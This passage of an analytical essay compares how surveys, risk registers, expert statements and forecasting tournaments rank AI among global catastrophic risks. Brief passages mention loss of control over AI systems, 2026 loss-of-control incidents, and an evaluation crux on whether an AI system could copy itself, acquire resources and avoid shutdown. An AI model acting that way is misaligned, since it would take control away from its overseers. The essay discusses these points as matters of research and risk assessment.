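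AI ranked as the eighth most likely crisis for 2026 but only the 30th most severe risk over the two years that follow. The two methods of counting can explain the gap. Only 4% of respondents chose AI as the most likely crisis, which was enough for eighth place. The other 96% could give it low severity scores without affecting that rank, but their scores pull down its average severity. In the short term, AI seems to worry a few respondents a great deal and most of them very little.

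AI's 4% is about 52 of the 1,302 respondents, and each percentage point is about 13 people. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures against other countries, came first with 18%, or about 234 people. Cyber insecurity and inequality, just below AI, had 3% each, and the seven risks from 11th to 17th place all had 2%. The gap between AI in eighth place and the risk in 17th is therefore about 26 people, or between 13 and 39 allowing for rounding. AI's place in the top ten depends on a small number of respondents.

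Some severity scores were also closer than the rankings suggest. Over two years, AI averaged 3.50 on a seven-point scale. Disruptions to critical infrastructure averaged 3.69, only 0.19 more, but ranked eight places higher, at 22nd. Over ten years, AI averaged 5.28 and societal polarization, in ninth place, averaged 5.12. The two would have tied if one respondent in six had given AI one point less.

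Geoeconomic confrontation, which ranked 19th over ten years, averaged 4.57, well below AI. The scores are enough to conclude that these respondents put AI in the upper part of the ten-year list, but not that they consider it the fifth most severe risk rather than the eighth.

The change in AI's position between the two periods is more informative than either rank. Its average score rises by 1.78 points from the two-year question to the ten-year question. Some of this rise reflects general pessimism, as respondents scored nearly every risk higher for the longer period, but societal polarization rises by only 0.47 and economic downturn by 0.22. AI also climbs 25 places, more than any other risk, and the World Economic Forum lists this climb among its key findings. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, and its score rises more than AI's.

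Respondents were more likely to expect a calm or stable decade for technological risks than for most other categories, so fifth place does not show that they expect technology to bring catastrophe. In the World Economic Forum's survey, a calm or stable outlook means a low or negligible risk of global catastrophes. Only 18% chose it for technological risks, but the organisers still describe technology as the relative outlier. For environmental risks, nearly three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy decade.

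The organisers also publish top-ten lists by age group and sector. In their commentary on the ten-year lists, they single out weapons of mass destruction as a concern of people under 30, armed conflict as a concern of academics and people in their sixties, and the concentration of strategic resources as a concern of governments. Each ranked tenth for the groups named. The organisers do not single out AI as a point of disagreement. Small differences between such groups would mean little in any case. Only 77 respondents were 70 or older, so if 12 of them had each scored AI one point higher, the group's average would have moved by about as much as the gap between fifth and ninth place on the global list.

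### Overlap with other risks

The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank over two years. Respondents may see the danger as still fairly distant, or they may count it as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The severity scores cannot separate these explanations. If respondents do count it under other risks, the low rank understates their worry about AI, because some of that worry is already included in risks near the top of the list.

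The items overlap considerably. A respondent who fears that AI will help someone engineer a plague could express this under AI, biological weapons or infectious diseases, a category that includes the release of man-made pathogens. The unemployment item expressly includes job losses from automation. Someone who fears that a government will use AI to watch its citizens might give a high score to "Censorship and surveillance". Loss of control is the only main argument for ranking AI high that doesn't obviously fit under another item.

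In a separate part of the survey, 934 respondents each received ten risks at random and, for each one, chose up to five other risks it was likely to trigger. According to the World Economic Forum, misinformation and cyber insecurity were among the risks that respondents linked most closely to AI.

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. The list had the same 33 items for both periods, so respondents could count AI-written propaganda as misinformation in either one, yet AI ranks fifth over ten years. Many respondents probably expect the harm from AI to become much worse after the first two years, perhaps because they expect systems to become more capable or organisations to use existing ones more widely.

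The overlap matters most in the question where people choose a single risk. A respondent who fears AI-written propaganda has to choose between AI and misinformation, so only one of them gets the vote. In the severity question, the same person can score both at 7. Respondents can also nominate a risk they think is missing, but the published ranking contains only the 33 items the organisers chose. If the list had included "loss of control of AI" and "AI-driven unemployment" as separate items, readers would at least know which one respondents considered more severe.

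### Changes from year to year

AI's rank on the severity lists barely changed over three editions. The figures for the earliest edition come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024).

| Edition | Respondents | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | 29th | 6th |
| 2025 | Over 900 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 1,302 | 30th | 5th |

*Global Risks Report 2025* (Elsner, Atkinson and Zahidi, 2025) drew on just over 900 experts, far fewer than the editions before and after it. The list of risks also changed, from 34 in 2024 to 33 in 2026. A rise from sixth place to fifth could easily come from a different mix of respondents. But three separate rounds gave nearly the same ten-year rank, even though AI systems advanced considerably between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025. This consistency suggests that the high position is not an accident of one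 sample.

In the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum suggested that AI rose sharply between the two periods probably because of the "possible systemic or even existential nature" of the risks. This is the organisers' interpretation. Respondents gave only numbers, which would fit a fear of mass unemployment equally well. In the 2025 edition, AI slipped to 31st place in the two-year ranking. The World Economic Forum noted that concern was low in a year when companies and individuals had adopted AI tools on a large scale, and raised the possibility of complacency.

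Answers to the question about the current year are much harder to compare over time. In the survey for the 2024 report, which ran from 4 September to 9 October 2023, respondents could choose up to five risks for the coming year instead of one. The World Economic Forum reported that 53% chose "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation", which ranked second behind extreme weather at 66%. That 53% can't be compared directly with the 4% for AI in 2026, because people with five choices can include AI without giving up their main concern, and the earlier item combined AI with misinformation, which has ranked high in every edition. In the two latest editions, which both allowed one choice, AI rose from outside the top ten to eighth.

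Recent events also seem to have a strong effect on the answers. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to the top of the two-year list in 2026, after a year of disputes over tariffs. Misinformation topped the same list in the 2024 edition, shortly before a period in which nearly three billion people were due to vote. Both changes could be sensible responses to new information about the near future. But crime and illicit economic activity fell from 15th place to 29th on the ten-year list between the 2025 and 2026 editions, which is harder to defend because the long-term danger from organised crime can hardly have shrunk that much in a year. Respondents finished the latest survey in September 2025, so their scores for AI don't reflect anything they have learned since, including the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

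### The Forum's own account of the danger

The chapter "AI at large" in the 2026 report covers work, society and war. It draws on interviews and workshops with experts as well as the survey, so it shows what the organisers fear and is only an indirect guide to what respondents had in mind.

The World Economic Forum gives two very different estimates of how technology will affect jobs. In the first, new technology will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. In the second, AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. In the chapter's bad scenario, productivity and unemployment rise together. The owners of AI and a small group of highly skilled workers take most of the gains, while graduates compete for casual work. Lower consumer spending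 could then cause a recession, and governments with large debts would have little money to respond.

The writers think that if AI systems approached or achieved general intelligence, whole categories of mental and creative work could be automated, and societies might have months instead of years to adapt. They treat general intelligence mainly as something that would speed up and widen the disruption of work, which is a much milder concern than the one behind Carlsmith's estimate.

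On society, the chapter warns that people who lose their jobs may also lose their sense of purpose, even if governments give them an income. Dependence on AI could also weaken critical thinking, and convincing fake videos could make it impossible to agree on basic facts. The chapter calls loss of control the "ultimate threat to societies". It describes people handing over one function after another to AI agents and automated systems and gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and government, which could happen without any machine plotting against them. It adds that using AI to develop more AI could leave technology companies unable to understand their own systems.

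The military risks are closer to the traditional idea of a global catastrophe. An automated warning system might mistake a missile test for an attack and set off another country's automated defences before any leader could intervene. The World Economic Forum considers this especially serious because countries are starting to use AI in parts of the command and control of nuclear weapons. It also worries about competition between the major powers and about small groups that might use AI to design biological weapons.

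The chapter devotes two short paragraphs to loss of control and does not discuss human extinction. Most of its recommendations concern retraining, social protection and public education, but it ends by calling for minimum international safety standards and compares the cooperation required to the safeguards on nuclear and biological weapons. If respondents shared the writers' priorities, fear of unemployment and social breakdown would explain much of AI's fifth place.

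### Business leaders and their own countries

A second survey in the same World Economic Forum report produced a quite different result for AI. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years, from a list of 34. AI was the top choice in three countries and among the top five in 20. Its average rank across South-Eastern Asia was fourth.

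The global survey covered a similar two-year period and ranked AI 30th, but its experts scored how severely each risk would harm the world, while the business leaders chose threats to one country. A risk can be pressing for an economy that depends on office services and still look minor beside wars and trade disputes elsewhere. The national samples were also small, averaging about 95 people per economy, so a few executives could move a risk into or out of a country's top five.

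### The Allianz Risk Barometer

For its risk barometer, Allianz asks risk management specialists about the dangers companies face. According to BriefGlance's *AI's Meteoric Rise Reshapes Global Business Risk Landscape in 2026* (2026), more than 3,300 people in 97 countries took part in the latest edition, and 32% named AI. AI moved from tenth place to second, the fastest rise in the barometer's history. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, and business interruption was third. In the United States, AI was fourth.

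About 1,050 people must have named AI in the Allianz survey, compared with the 52 who chose it as the most likely global crisis in the Forum's survey. A few individuals' opinions therefore affect AI's position far less in the Allianz ranking. But the Allianz figure measures how many specialists count AI as a concern, not how much damage they expect it to do.

They are mostly concerned about damage that leads to lawsuits or failed projects. BriefGlance lists unreliable systems, poor data, a shortage of skilled staff, biased automated decisions and the misuse of other people's intellectual property. It is often unclear who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Ludovic Subran, Allianz's chief economist, described AI as a source of "operational, legal and reputational risk". None of these problems requires AGI, and some, such as chatbots making mistakes, would be less serious if AI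 were more capable.

Nearly half of the respondents thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, while a fifth thought the opposite. Respondents can consistently see AI as both a net benefit and a major risk, because a company that depends heavily on a useful technology has more to lose when it fails. A headline calling AI the world's second biggest risk would badly misrepresent their views, since many of them are glad to have it.

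The Allianz list has the same problem with categories as the Forum's. Michael Bruch, who leads the company's risk consulting, said that AI is "supercharging threats" to computer security. If criminals use AI to break into a company's network, a risk manager may well count the attack as a cyber incident. AI's influence on the top two places could therefore be larger than its 32% suggests, though nobody can calculate how much larger from the published shares.

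Recent experience also affects these rankings. Natural catastrophes fell to fifth place after a quieter hurricane season in 2025, although one quiet season is a poor guide to the next. AI's rise is better justified, because companies use the technology in more of their work and are therefore more exposed to its failures than they were a year earlier. That would be an equally good reason to rank AI higher even if it never became more capable.

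## Lists and statements by analysts, governments and scientists

Surveys such as the World Economic Forum's use a fixed rule to rank risks from many people's answers. Analysts and officials who write their own lists choose and word the items themselves, and can put them in any order they are willing to defend. They don't have to publish scores, so a reader often can't tell whether second place was close to third or far ahead of it. If a list has two authors and one changes their mind, the whole order may change.

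Lists and statements have an advantage over a survey's average score because their writers can explain their views. An analyst who ranks AI eighth can write three pages on which danger they mean, how it would come about and when.

### Eurasia Group's Top Risks

Each January the political consultancy Eurasia Group publishes a list of ten risks for the year ahead. Eurasia Group (2026) described the risks on its latest list as the biggest threats to the "trajectories of nations, industries, and institutions", which can include dangers that kill nobody. The firm's founder and its chairman, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026), ranked "US political revolution" first, by which they mean President Trump's attempt to dismantle the checks on his power. They ranked "AI eats its users" eighth, between deflation in China (seventh) and a stalemate over North American trade (ninth).

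The AI item is about business models. Bremmer and Kupchan think AI is revolutionary but can't yet earn what investors expect. Only about 10% of American firms were using it to produce goods and services, while total AI-driven investment looked likely to pass $3 trillion by 2030. AI companies would need roughly ten times their current revenue to justify that investment, and some were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026 or 2027. Bremmer and Kupchan expected a number of leading companies to respond by copying social media, putting advertising in conversations, profiting from personal data and designing chatbots to keep people talking. They thought users would lose privacy and the habit of thinking for themselves, and democracies would have fewer informed citizens.

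AGI appears in this argument only as a promise that raised investors' expectations. Bremmer and Kupchan set aside "superhuman machines" and worry instead about "the decline of thinking, feeling, social humans". Their argument also assumes that AGI won't arrive during the year, since a company that had built it would presumably have better ways to make money than exploiting lonely teenagers.

Their evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Major platforms were already experimenting with advertisements in conversations. The authors cite a survey of 1,030 people in which 42% of American high-school students said they or their friends had used AI for companionship. They also cite falling literacy and numeracy scores across the West, but offer no evidence that AI caused the fall.

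In their foreword, Bremmer and Kupchan call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created". This is compatible with eighth place because the list covers a single year. Readers who saw only the ranking would conclude that the two are fairly relaxed about AI.

The authors also list several fears they think people exaggerate, which survey respondents can indicate only by giving low scores. The first of these "red herrings" is the fear that Trump's trade war will keep escalating. The World Economic Forum's respondents had chosen geoeconomic confrontation, which includes tariffs, as the most likely global crisis of 2026. Both lists appeared in January 2026, with nearly opposite assessments of tariffs.

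Eurasia Group has included AI in its list of top risks every year since 2023, but the danger it describes keeps changing. In 2023, "Weapons of mass disruption" ranked third, mainly because AI could help demagogues and autocrats spread disinformation. "Ungoverned AI" ranked fourth in 2024 and "AI unbound" eighth in 2025, both about technology advancing faster than regulation. Because the AI problem and the other risks on the list had changed, the fall from third to eighth doesn't mean that the firm came to see AI as safer. AGI was not the listed item in any of the four years.

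### The Global Challenges Foundation's five risks

The Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012 to study very large disasters. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five dangers to human life on Earth, in this order: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, "AI in military decision-making" and asteroids. Different experts wrote the main article on each, so the order is best read as chapter order, and AI's place before asteroids is little evidence of which is worse.

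Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the article on AI. She is concerned with decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Several armies already use them. Because these systems work so quickly, rival armies feel they must have them too, and each side has less time to think before responding to the other. A system may give bad advice if it meets a situation unlike anything in its training data or if an enemy feeds it misleading data, and commanders in a hurry may follow that advice.

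Garcia considers the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons the gravest of these dangers. Like the World Economic Forum, Garcia worries about false alarms, but also that hackers might interfere with an early-warning system. A government might also begin to doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

None of this requires AGI. The systems Garcia describes are dangerous because people trust them with decisions that the systems aren't good enough to make. This is almost the reverse of the problem in Carlsmith's argument, where systems are so capable that people can't contain them. More reliable AI would remove some of the danger Garcia describes, but not the pressure to decide faster than the enemy.

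The worst outcome under the AI heading is a nuclear war, which also belongs under weapons of mass destruction. Wilfred Wan, who directs the weapons of mass destruction programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote the article on those weapons. He agrees that AI in nuclear command is important, but complains that discussion of new technology and nuclear weapons has focused on it too narrowly. He is arguably more worried that armies are mixing conventional and nuclear missions, so that an attack with ordinary weapons could look like an attempt to destroy a nuclear arsenal. He gives the example of Ukraine's drone operation in June 2025, which Russia might have interpreted this way. If the foundation had asked Wan to write about AI as well, its AI chapter might have been more modest.

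The chapter on asteroids describes a danger that scientists can measure. Astronomers think they have found more than 96% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide. Space agencies start assessing ways to deflect an object if it is wider than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Garcia has no comparable measurements or thresholds for military AI, and she points out that governments have not agreed on a common framework for assessing its risks. She makes a good case that the danger is real but gives no way to compare its size with that of the other four.

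### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Two years later it created the Doomsday Clock, which represents the danger of a man-made global catastrophe as the time left before midnight. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the clock every year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026 it chose 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far, and gave its reasons in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

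The board names nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among the dangers. But it publishes one time for all of them, so nobody can say how much of the clock's move from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight is due to AI. The seconds also don't correspond to a probability, so the drop of about 4.5% doesn't mean that a catastrophe became 4.5% more likely.

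The clock also partly measures how governments behave. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether people have taken steps against the threats. A government decision can therefore move them closer to midnight even in a year when the technology becomes no more dangerous. For instance, the board criticises the Trump administration for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI safety.

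According to the board, AI mostly makes other dangers worse. It could help someone design a pathogen that people have no defence against, or spread so much false information that societies can't deal sensibly with nuclear weapons, pandemics or the climate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* also cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons but that AI might well be part of the systems advising that person. The board thinks that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see inside would be dangerous even if a human made the final decision.

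The board's recommendations likewise ask governments to make it harder to create biological threats with AI, and ask the United States, Russia and China to discuss limits on AI in their armed forces, especially in nuclear command. They do not mention AGI, or systems that pursue goals of their own. The clock is therefore evidence that a group of prominent scientists and security experts takes AI seriously as a danger, but it gives almost no indication of how they would rank AI against nuclear war, and none of how they would rank AGI.

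### Government assessments

The British government lists the risks it needs to prepare for in two documents. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 longer-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or everyday life. It has no separate item for AGI, but its technology group includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)", along with cyber threats and the dominance of a few large technology companies.

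The government chose not to give these 26 risks probability scores. It reasoned that the traditional method of estimating an event's likelihood and harm works less well for chronic risks, which are lasting conditions that affect many systems at once. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They advise readers to combine several risks, even at random, and work out what would happen. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, companies try to hire more security staff, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many companies exposed.

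The British government's division of risks into acute and chronic is sensible for planning but unhelpful for ranking. The government classes outbreaks of infectious disease as acute and AI as chronic, so it assesses them by different methods in different documents. The division also suits some AI dangers better than others. Growing dependence on automated systems is clearly chronic, but a sudden loss of control over a powerful system would be an emergency.

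The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces a set of scenarios that officials developed in 2023. According to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), in the mildest of the five, AI advances slowly and causes less disruption than people expected. In the most extreme, progress takes off, the economy grows strongly, many workers lose their jobs and AI poses "severe risks". The office says the scenarios are a way to explore plausible futures and aren't a statement of policy. Including a take-off scenario shows only that officials think ministers should have a plan for it, not that they think it is probable.

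A U.S. law from the 2020s requires the intelligence agencies to report every year on threats to national security. The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) concentrates on the most direct and serious threats to the country, mainly over the next year. AI has its own section, which comes before those on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The agencies explain that they describe threats to the homeland first and then arrange the rest by type and region, so the order of the sections is not necessarily a ranking. Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed a structure of priorities already laid out. The agencies' top concerns for the homeland include drug trafficking, migration, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but not AI.

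The agencies neither score AI nor estimate the harm it could do, though they give figures for some other threats. They report more than 38,000 American deaths from synthetic opioids in a year, and a projected rise in the number of missiles able to reach the United States, from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The section on AI is mainly about competition with China, which aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. From this point of view, the danger is that America's rivals will have better AI, and slowing down would make things worse. The agencies don't mention AGI, but they say it is essential that people "maintain control of the machines", and they want careful engineering to limit the risks of autonomy before anyone deploys military AI widely.

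Political priorities also seem to affect which uses of AI the agencies discuss. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three editions of their threat assessment. In 2024 the agencies warned that authoritarian governments might use AI for fake content, surveillance and repression. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes but focused more on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield. In 2026 they gave AI much more prominence but said nothing meaningful about disinformation or election interference. Defense One notes that over the same two years the Trump administration and the Republican party dismantled programmes against misinformation, which European officials still considered a serious threat. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the danger had shrunk. Despite its headline, the article describes AI in the 2026 assessment as something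 that affects many other threats rather than as a separate threat that rose in a ranking.

The research organisation RAND prepared a third government assessment, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), under another American statute. It covered AI as one of six hazards, along with nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It considered AI in general, a much broader category than Garcia's military systems and, again, not limited to AGI.

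### The 2023 statement on extinction

A signed statement is a different kind of evidence from a list, because its organisers write the text and other people decide whether to sign it. The best-known example on AI is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It calls on the world to treat reducing the danger that AI will cause human extinction as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

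Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the day the AI extinction statement appeared. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories specialised in other dangers, such as the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact.

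The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A view is common knowledge when many people hold it and each knows that the others do. This makes it easier for a researcher who has kept quiet for fear of looking foolish to speak up. After the statement came out in May 2023, nobody could reasonably claim that only outsiders worried about extinction from AI, even allowing for some signatories' commercial interest in making their products sound powerful.

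The statement is much less useful for ranking the risks, because "alongside" doesn't mean "above" or "equal to". Fortune nevertheless reported it as a warning that AI threatened survival "on par with" nuclear war and pandemics. One signatory might think the chance of extinction this century is 10% from AI, 3% from pandemics and 1% from nuclear war, while another might think it is 1%, 2% and 3%. They would rank the three dangers in opposite orders, but both could sign without hesitation.

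The sentence is also about priorities, so a person might sign because they thought work on extinction from AI was neglected, even if they believed nuclear war was the greater danger. The sentence doesn't mention climate change, but the words "such as" mean that the risks it lists are only examples, so the omission isn't evidence that the signatories thought climate change less serious. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went further than the text the others had signed when he said that AI needed "the same level of effort" as the world had devoted to nuclear war.

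A count of signatures shows that the concern is widespread enough among prominent people to matter, but not what share of experts have it. Survey organisers know how many people answered, so they can report that 4% of respondents chose AI. Three hundred signatures on a statement could represent nearly everyone the organisers approached or a small minority, and people who disagreed had no way to vote against it.

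### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A few signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023.

The new statement says much more about how things could go wrong. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no good way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop technical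 and political ways to do this. They want governments and companies to have the option to pause, but don't ask anyone to pause now.

The statement combines two of the main arguments for ranking AI high, automated research and competition, and the people making it have inside knowledge of the research. It is reasonable evidence that many of them think the problem is close enough to prepare for. But it doesn't name AGI, and it can't be used to rank AI against other risks because it doesn't mention extinction, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

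The signatories' personal comments show that people with different views signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that people must coordinate to survive. Matthew Rahtz of Google wants to avoid "catastrophic harms from AGI". Laura Weidinger, also of Google, writes that if AI will transform the world as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. Gao would presumably rank AI at or near the top of any list of dangers to humanity. Weidinger's comment doesn't indicate where she would rank it, but both signatures count equally toward the total.

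## Probabilities given by AI researchers and forecasters

A few researchers have asked people directly how likely they think a disaster is, which signatures and analysts' lists don't show. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the same group of people answered questions about AI, nuclear war and pandemics, so readers can use the answers to rank these risks. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, but only about AI.

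### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on short-term questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers found these experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

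Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers combined the two groups into mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read the forecasts and reasons of another. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid for accurate answers to short-term questions and for persuasive written explanations. For the long-term questions, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the typical superforecaster and the typical expert would answer. This gave participants a reason to understand opinions they disagreed with, but it couldn't reward them for being right about 2100.

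Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, explains that an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population, would not have counted. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so a disaster could qualify even if it left a few scattered survivors.

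The table gives each group's median probability that these events would happen by 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts gave AI the highest probability of causing either outcome.

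Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests why. By the superforecasters' numbers, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. By the experts' numbers, the shares are 25% and 7%. These shares are rough, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people. Still, both groups apparently agreed with Ord that a nuclear war would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild, and were less confident that an AI catastrophe would.

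The experts' ranking is less solid than it looks because different specialists estimated each risk. AI specialists gave the figures for AI, nuclear specialists those for nuclear war, and biological risk specialists those for engineered pathogens. Only the totals come from all the experts together. The estimates for catastrophe, 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear war, therefore come from different people. If the AI specialists were more pessimistic in general, AI could rank first without anyone having compared the two risks and judged AI worse. The superforecasters answered all of these questions, so their ranking does compare the risks directly.

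Experts also thought engineered pathogens were more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, while superforecasters thought the reverse. The largest relative gap in the table is for pathogens, where the experts' 1% is a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The experts' figure for extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters', although the difference in percentage points is larger than for pathogens.

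The reported risk can therefore vary greatly depending on which group is quoted. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes The Economist's account, which gives both groups' figures for AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports only that the tournament put extinction from AI this century near 3%. That is the AI specialists' median, and the article doesn't mention that more than half the participants were superforecasters, whose median was below 0.4%.

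Superforecasters expected nearly all the danger from AI to come after 2030. They put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by that year at 0.01% and extinction at 0.0001%, or one in a million. Their figure for a catastrophe by 2100 is more than 200 times higher, though the period is only about ten times longer. On these forecasts, AI would rank near the bottom of a list of risks for the 2020s and near the top of a list for the century. The World Economic Forum's two-year and ten-year lists show a similar pattern.

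Participants in the tournament forecast the risk from AI in general, not AGI specifically. But the organisers also asked them to assume that AGI, or AI with similarly large effects on the world, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters then more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Some of their optimism thus came from doubt that such systems would exist by 2070. They finished forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

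### Why months of argument changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either the experts or the superforecasters towards the other group's view. The organisers had hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce a rough consensus.

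They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially about events so distant that nobody will ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is consistent with this explanation. But someone with good reasons to expect AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also make extreme forecasts only for the long term, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias.

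Some of the trouble may have had more mundane causes. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster unusually concerned about AI, who found that many of his colleagues suspected the recent progress was another round of hype and that he couldn't get them to look at it closely. Participants also had 59 questions to discuss, which left little time for each.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to find out why they disagreed, a method it calls adversarial collaboration. The "concerned" participants, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because the institute chose participants who disagreed, neither figure is an estimate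 of what experts or superforecasters think in general.

Again, neither side changed its estimates much. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the sceptics still thought humanity would almost certainly survive the century. It is hard to attribute the gap to a failure to imagine AGI, since the sceptics expected something very like it.

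Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that the two sides might at least agree on what to watch for. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

A crux is useful only if the answer that would change people's minds is reasonably likely. Suppose two groups are 20 percentage points apart, and a "yes" would bring them five points closer while a "no" would change nothing. If the chance of a "yes" is 20%, the question should close the gap by one point on average. The institute expected one of the strongest cruxes in the actual study to have about the same effect, closing roughly one point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement would therefore probably remain even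 after the participants learned everything they expected to learn by 2030.

The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of the agreement comes from the change of definition, since this set of outcomes is much broader than extinction or permanent collapse. Still, the sceptics' answer shows that they were far from thinking AI harmless, even though they put the danger this century at about one in 800. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picks out that answer as one of the most thought-provoking results.

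The remaining disagreement was mostly about where to start. Sceptics began with the facts that humanity has never gone extinct and that people have usually had time to adapt to new technology, so they wanted strong evidence before moving far from a tiny probability. The concerned participants began with the prospect of building something more capable than humans, and thought that anyone who called this safe had to explain why. Each side could understand the other's arguments and still find them insufficient. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a later journal version of the study, describes the work as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

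### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she writes that people have often underestimated how robust the surveys' method is, partly because the group described it too briefly in 2022. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, so the answers predate all the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

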